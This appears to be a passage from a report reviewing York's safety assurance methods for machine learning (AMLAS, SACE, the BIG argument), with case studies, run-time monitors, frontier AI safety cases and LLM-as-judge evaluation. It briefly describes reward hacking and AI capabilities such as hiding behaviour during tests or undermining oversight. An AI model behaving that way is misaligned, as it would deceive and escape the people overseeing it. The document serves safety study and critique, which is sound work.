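Performance also had to hold across different land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, daylight hours and seasons. The scope excluded night-time, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

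In the main internal test, the network missed fires in 8 of 1,000 image tiles and raised no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues convert this to a detection rate of 99.2%, which is correct only if every tile contained a fire. If fewer than 160 tiles did, the network missed more than 5% of the tiles with fires. The team also chose its cut-offs for a miss and a false alarm after analysing the scores, so the result is less independent than it looks.

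For verification, people from another organisation chose images from places including New Zealand, Tokyo and the Canadian prairies. The model failed on every urban image, with many false detections. The developers already knew that intense heat in cities could be mislabelled as fire in their training data. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should record urban areas as a limit on the model's use. This is reasonable, but the original scope included urban land, so the model did not meet its robustness requirement as written.

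For integration testing, the team ran the network on hardware in a simulation of satellite passes, using real images of Oregon. They had planned to check its fires against those from FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times. They inspected the detections by eye instead, and because some pixels were ambiguous they counted errors in three ways:

| Reading of ambiguous cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
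|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections in total, so the miss rate is below 1% even on the critical reading. This is good evidence that the network meets the 95% requirement, though it is limited by the scope and by the reliance on inspection by eye.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues describe the limit of 52 as "marginally missed" on the critical reading, but the count was 96, nearly double. The limit is generous, because it is the average number of FIRMS false alarms for the entire United States, applied here to Oregon alone. It also covers a month, whereas the counts come from simulated passes, so the tests cannot show that the system would meet it on any of the three readings.

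### Emergency braking outside York

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS in Sweden to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and reported the work in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They believed this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who had not developed it. They released the software and the full safety case for others to inspect and reuse, which few companies do.

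They deliberately chose a very narrow set of operating conditions, and the safety case was still large. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, and its high-level guidance left them many details to settle for themselves. They drew attention to three difficulties:

- Synthetic training images made the negative examples, which contain no pedestrian, especially doubtful. A simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled, so it probably lacks many of the things a real camera could mistake for a person.
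- Measures of object detection are not intuitive, and the team needed internal training to use them.
- The formula for choosing between candidate models already contains the important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

The last two difficulties, like the problem with the stop-sign score, arise when developers choose a measure. AMLAS requires them to document that choice, but they still need to understand what the measure rewards.

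### Extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting and receiving rewards rather than from labelled examples. The 2021 guidance only partly covers this, because there is no fixed data set to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, including Hawkins, 2025) replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties now apply to the experience that training provides. For instance, a simulator has to reproduce real movement accurately and cover the conditions the machine will meet.

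Developers must also watch for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through unintended behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load. Verification therefore has to measure safety directly instead of relying on the reward.

The paper's example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a destination before its energy runs out. It must succeed at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The verification team added trials in which the vehicle starts close to the obstacle:

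| Measure | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500 trials) | Start near obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.94 steps | 15.51 steps | 23.48 steps |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails two of them near the obstacle. The extra trials revealed this weakness, which the random ones had missed. They advise going back to the data management stage.

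The results are weaker evidence than the paper claims, however. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so it cannot establish a success rate of at least 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle is also within the margin of error. The time limit applies to every mission, but the team compared it with an average of 16 steps, which is compatible with many missions taking more than 20. Imrie and colleagues plan a larger demonstration with a physical robot.

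### Use and limits

Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has also supported guidance from England's National Health Service, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and an international standards project for road vehicles. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, a talk by Thales safety engineer Murali (2026), covers aligning the assurance of naval cameras with AMLAS. These uses are evidence that engineers find the method usable, but they don't establish whether it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues say only that published studies give some evidence of applicability and that their own evaluation continues.

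Like the argument in Hawkins's thesis, AMLAS's top-level argument rests on an explicit assumption about earlier work: that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. The wildfire limit of 52 false alarms was one such requirement, and a model that met it could still raise too many for Oregon. The safety case for the whole system has to justify the assumption, and York wrote its SACE guidance partly for that purpose.

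AMLAS was written mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled data and then freeze it before use. Paterson and colleagues leave unsupervised learning and continuous assurance in service to future work, and say they focus primarily on traditional models rather than generative ones such as large language models. Scoping starts from a known system and a known role for the component, which developers of a general-purpose model often don't have.

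## Whole autonomous systems and general-purpose AI

An AMLAS safety case can show that a car's pedestrian detector meets its requirements, but the car is safe only if those requirements are right. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) explains how to derive them by analysing the whole system and its surroundings. Hawkins said in a University of York announcement that assurance must cover the system, its environment and the interactions that take place there.

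SACE supplements an ordinary safety process. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues likewise say that existing processes still apply to autonomy in general but need extra methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The current version of SACE, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued in July 2026, mainly changes the verification stage.

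### Deriving requirements for a whole system

Developers begin by defining what the system will do by itself. An office delivery robot may carry packages but rely on a person to load them. The developers then write an operational domain model, which describes where the system will work. The model has to specify a wall's material, because some sensors cannot detect translucent walls. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the model should treat children and adults separately. But too many distinctions produce more combinations than anyone can analyse.

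Within this domain, developers write operating scenarios, such as the robot and a member of staff approaching the same corner from opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. A missed scenario gets no analysis or protection, so they recommend checking the list against data from systems in use and designing systems that can adapt safely to unexpected situations.

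To find hazards, developers break each scenario into steps and pick out the points where the system must make a decision. At each one they compare the real situation with the system's belief about it, and work out the result of every available option. For a robot with an object in its path, the analysis comes to this:

| Option | Robot has detected the object | Robot has not detected it |
|---|---|---|
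| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision |
| Change path | Safe | Not possible |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction |

This covers a case that a search for faulty sensors would miss, in which the robot detects the object and drives into it anyway. An insulin pump might also measure rising blood sugar correctly and keep the dose the same. False detections can be dangerous too. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the vehicle behind may run into it. The table counts a change of path as safe, but that is true only if the new path is clear, so developers also have to consider other people and objects nearby.

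Next, the developers write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control these hazards. Its requirements concern behaviour visible from outside. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Requirements for the brakes come later. The concept may also restrict operation after a failure. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could continue at low speed to take its passengers somewhere safe.

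The developers then break the requirements down through the design, using an adaptation of the software patterns that Hawkins and Kelly wrote years earlier. They repeat the same checks at each tier. For example, a car's controller might be divided into sensing, control and actuation, and sensing might be divided into a camera, a laser sensor and satellite positioning. If a bought-in sensor cannot meet its requirement, the developers change the design and derive the requirements again. They can use AMLAS for any component that relies on machine learning.

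All this supports a claim about safety inside the defined operating context. A separate part of the safety case covers operation outside that context, whether a person has taken control as planned or the system has left it by accident. Developers must show that the system recognises the boundary and crosses it safely in both directions, and they must define a strategy for minimising risk while the system is outside it.

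SACE gives developers a way to justify the requirements that AMLAS takes as given. Its top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe", and Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of this already exists. They illustrate the difficulty of defining this with a UK Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars. The commission asked whether a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Developers following SACE in the wildfire project would still have needed a standard for how many false alarms are tolerable.

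There is some evidence that other engineers find SACE useful. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes a method for railway systems still at the concept stage and names SACE as a strong influence. Hawkins and Osborne, two of SACE's authors, also worked with Mulvana and others on a 2024 review of experience with SACE in nuclear robotics, so that review is not an independent evaluation.

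### Monitoring a system in use

SACE's activities end before the system goes into service, although its top claim covers the system's whole life. Once the system is in service, someone has to check that the assumptions behind the safety case remain true. Run-time monitors do some of this checking. They track a component's inputs, outputs and behaviour during operation, and trigger a response if they detect a problem.

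In 2023 Hawkins and Philippa Ryan proposed analysing the safety argument to decide what to monitor. The analysis identifies the assumptions that safety depends on, and the weakly supported ones are good candidates for monitoring. For example, the safe distance between two cars depends on assumptions about their brakes and road friction. If the evidence about friction comes mostly from dry roads, the car needs to be able to detect a slippery road and increase the distance.

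*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple monitor that stops an AI flight stabiliser from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to a drone's propellers. Another design switches to a conventional function when the AI component performs badly. Poor performance is difficult to detect in an image classifier, because the monitor has no correct answer to compare the output with while the system is running.

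Another possibility is to train the monitor, as Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues did in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (2024). A learned monitor is also a machine-learning component, so its developers have to answer the same AMLAS questions about data and verification as they do for the component it monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that separate research communities had developed different monitoring methods, and that each method covers only some of the risks. The paper brings these methods into one framework and applies it to a vision-based aircraft landing system.

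The monitors' findings should also change the safety case, as in the last stage of Hawkins's six-stage method. Ryan, Hawkins, McDermid and Habli addressed this idea in *A Framework to Characterise Dynamic Safety Assurance*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety.

### The BIG argument

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy launched the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument in March 2025. It combines York's existing methods in one structure and adds a part for general-purpose models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind. An ethics argument is at the top. One or more system arguments support it, and each of those relies on arguments about the AI models inside the system.

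**Ethics.** Developers argue that the system does good, avoids unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy. They must also show that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly among everyone affected, which rules out a system where one group bears risk but gets no benefit. As part of this argument, they would justify the definition of "sufficiently safe" that SACE assumes.

The paper's example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has to watch a user who is partly undressed, and it can put the user in touch with a remote support team. Closer monitoring might prevent an injury but would intrude further on the user's privacy. Engineers can write such concerns as formal rules and analyse them for conflicts, but people still have to decide which concern should prevail. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements.

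The **system safety** part follows SACE but gives more attention to organisations and working practices. For example, official procedure in intensive care requires nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it before the prescription is written. An AI system that always required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

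**Purpose-specific models.** AMLAS provides this part. One example is a reinforcement-learning model, developed by Jia and colleagues without Hawkins, that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can cause serious harm. The researchers changed the model's inputs and added a penalty for large changes during training:

| Source of the dose | Large changes, out of 2,160 | Share |
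|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The hazard analysis led to a useful change in training. But the modified model still made large changes nearly three times as often as clinicians, and the researchers had trained it to improve on this measure. The figures therefore don't show that patients would do better.

For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues redrew an argument by Clymer and colleagues, who had proposed ways of justifying the safety of advanced AI. The top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, developers argue either that the model is unable to cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These controls can include the model's own trustworthy behaviour and oversight by other AI systems that developers have reason to trust.

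Habli and colleagues added a requirement to define terms such as "unacceptable outcomes", but the template doesn't give developers a method for establishing that a model is trustworthy. They say research on these arguments is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny. This is the least developed part of BIG, and they call for case studies on real AI systems.

### Judging a model by its capabilities or its use

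Habli and colleagues object that work on safety cases for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) considers a model's capabilities in isolation from any deployment. In safety engineering, a system is safe or unsafe for a particular use in a particular place. They apply this principle even to dangerous knowledge. Google DeepMind describes one capability as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues argue that this description already assigns the model a role in a larger system, as a public source of knowledge or a search tool. They also claim that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own.

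They concede, however, that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are concerning in any context. They say developers should make sure with high confidence that models do not exhibit them, and should assess the safety risk as soon as the deployment context is known.

Developers have good reasons to start with capabilities. In an inability argument, they claim that a model is safe because its dangerous capabilities fall below certain thresholds. If the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon under any conditions, they don't need to list the conditions of use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on such arguments. They also expected models to cross the thresholds eventually, after which developers would have to argue that nobody will use the capabilities to cause unacceptable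 harm. That argument has to cover the deployment, including who can access the model and what safeguards are in place.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise expects safety cases to include evidence about the deployment context and the company's organisation. The York objection is therefore strong against a safety case made only of capability tests, but does not apply to everyone working on frontier safety cases.

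A publicly released model also has a context, which is open-ended use by a very large number of people. This context is much harder to describe than an office or even a street, and some users will actively look for harmful uses. Capability tests help because they can reveal what a model could do at worst without developers having to predict who will ask. Developers of a public model need both SACE and capability tests because the two address different questions.

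The claim that a model cannot produce harm on its own is weakest for AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses each action, and the same tools may be connected to many different models, so whether an agent is dangerous may depend mostly on the model. One could reply that any harm comes from the whole system, including the tools and permissions. This reply draws attention to permissions, which developers can restrict, but it makes the claim true by definition.

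Agents also make SACE's analysis of decisions harder to carry out. The office robot has four options when it meets an obstacle, but an agent that can write and run code has no such short list. A company may also run an agent on its own computers long before releasing it. Those computers are a deployment context too, so risk assessment has to start there.

Habli wrote a further critique with two colleagues at York, but without Hawkins. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace how the definitions by Clymer and Buhl and their colleagues spread into the International AI Safety Report and other major documents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and AISI researchers built templates from Clymer and colleagues' components. Feakins and colleagues point out that the original papers justified the use of safety cases by their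 record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record supports the new safety cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones, and the evidence for safety cases is weak even in those industries.

The BIG paper presents its seven authors' joint position on frontier AI. Neither that position nor Hawkins's comment on SACE reveals his personal views on extreme AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI.

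### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to check the output of another, because people cannot review it all. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues asked what evidence would justify relying on such a judge where mistakes could hurt someone. With help from a specialist in anaesthesia and critical care, they devised a fictional clinic that assesses patients before surgery.

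One agent plays the surgeon and proposes an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the patient's record, writes a summary of the risks and chooses which specialists to consult. Each specialist agent writes its own summary, with supporting extracts from the record. The judge then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives five scores:

| What the judge compares | Weight |
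|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical items, from a list of safety rules | 30% |
| Correctness and precision | 20% |
| Order of priority | 10% |
| Recommended actions | 10% |

A total of 90 or more counts as high agreement, and 70 to 89 as medium. If the anaesthetist misses a major critical item, the judge can award no more than 0.40 for that row. The total can then be no higher than 69, which is low agreement, and the case is referred to a person.

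The limit on the total is essential because it stops high scores elsewhere from offsetting dangerous omissions. Without it, a summary that missed one major item but had full marks for everything else would score 82, and one that missed several could still score 76.

The limit does not help if both agents miss the same risk. Clegg and colleagues give the example of a patient who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin. The drug can leave the lungs sensitive, perhaps permanently, to the high levels of oxygen that are routine under general anaesthetic, and the resulting lung damage is often fatal. If neither agent finds the drug in the record, the judge has no disagreement to detect, and the total could be 100. A safety rule about bleomycin would help only if an agent found evidence of the drug. The team also had to keep the lists of rules short, because the agents became less consistent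 with longer ones.

Even the simple scores were not clearly defined. When asked, the model gave a formula for the share of risks covered, but it had not included this formula in the prompt it wrote for the judge. The judge also has to recognise that "arterial oxygen saturation" and "SpO2" mean the same thing. For correctness, the prompt included an instruction to "penalise" errors but did not specify by how much. Clegg and colleagues conclude that developers should define every measure explicitly and pass calculations to ordinary software that people can check. They doubt the value of scores based on vague judgements, even if the judge's scores are consistent.

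They deliberately reported no error rates, since these would depend on the model. The study therefore carefully analyses how such a judge could fail, but it cannot show how often one does. The same four authors continued the work in *Arguing the Safety of Agentic AI using LLM-as-Judge Evaluations*, a paper for SAFECOMP 2026.

Other researchers have since tested judges directly, and their results support the caution. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already classed as safe. This is a serious weakness for a hospital that wants a judge to apply local rules. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally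 poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Different judges also gave conflicting verdicts on the same material. Clegg and colleagues suggest sending a case to a person when evaluators disagree. This would catch some of these errors, but not those that all the evaluators share.
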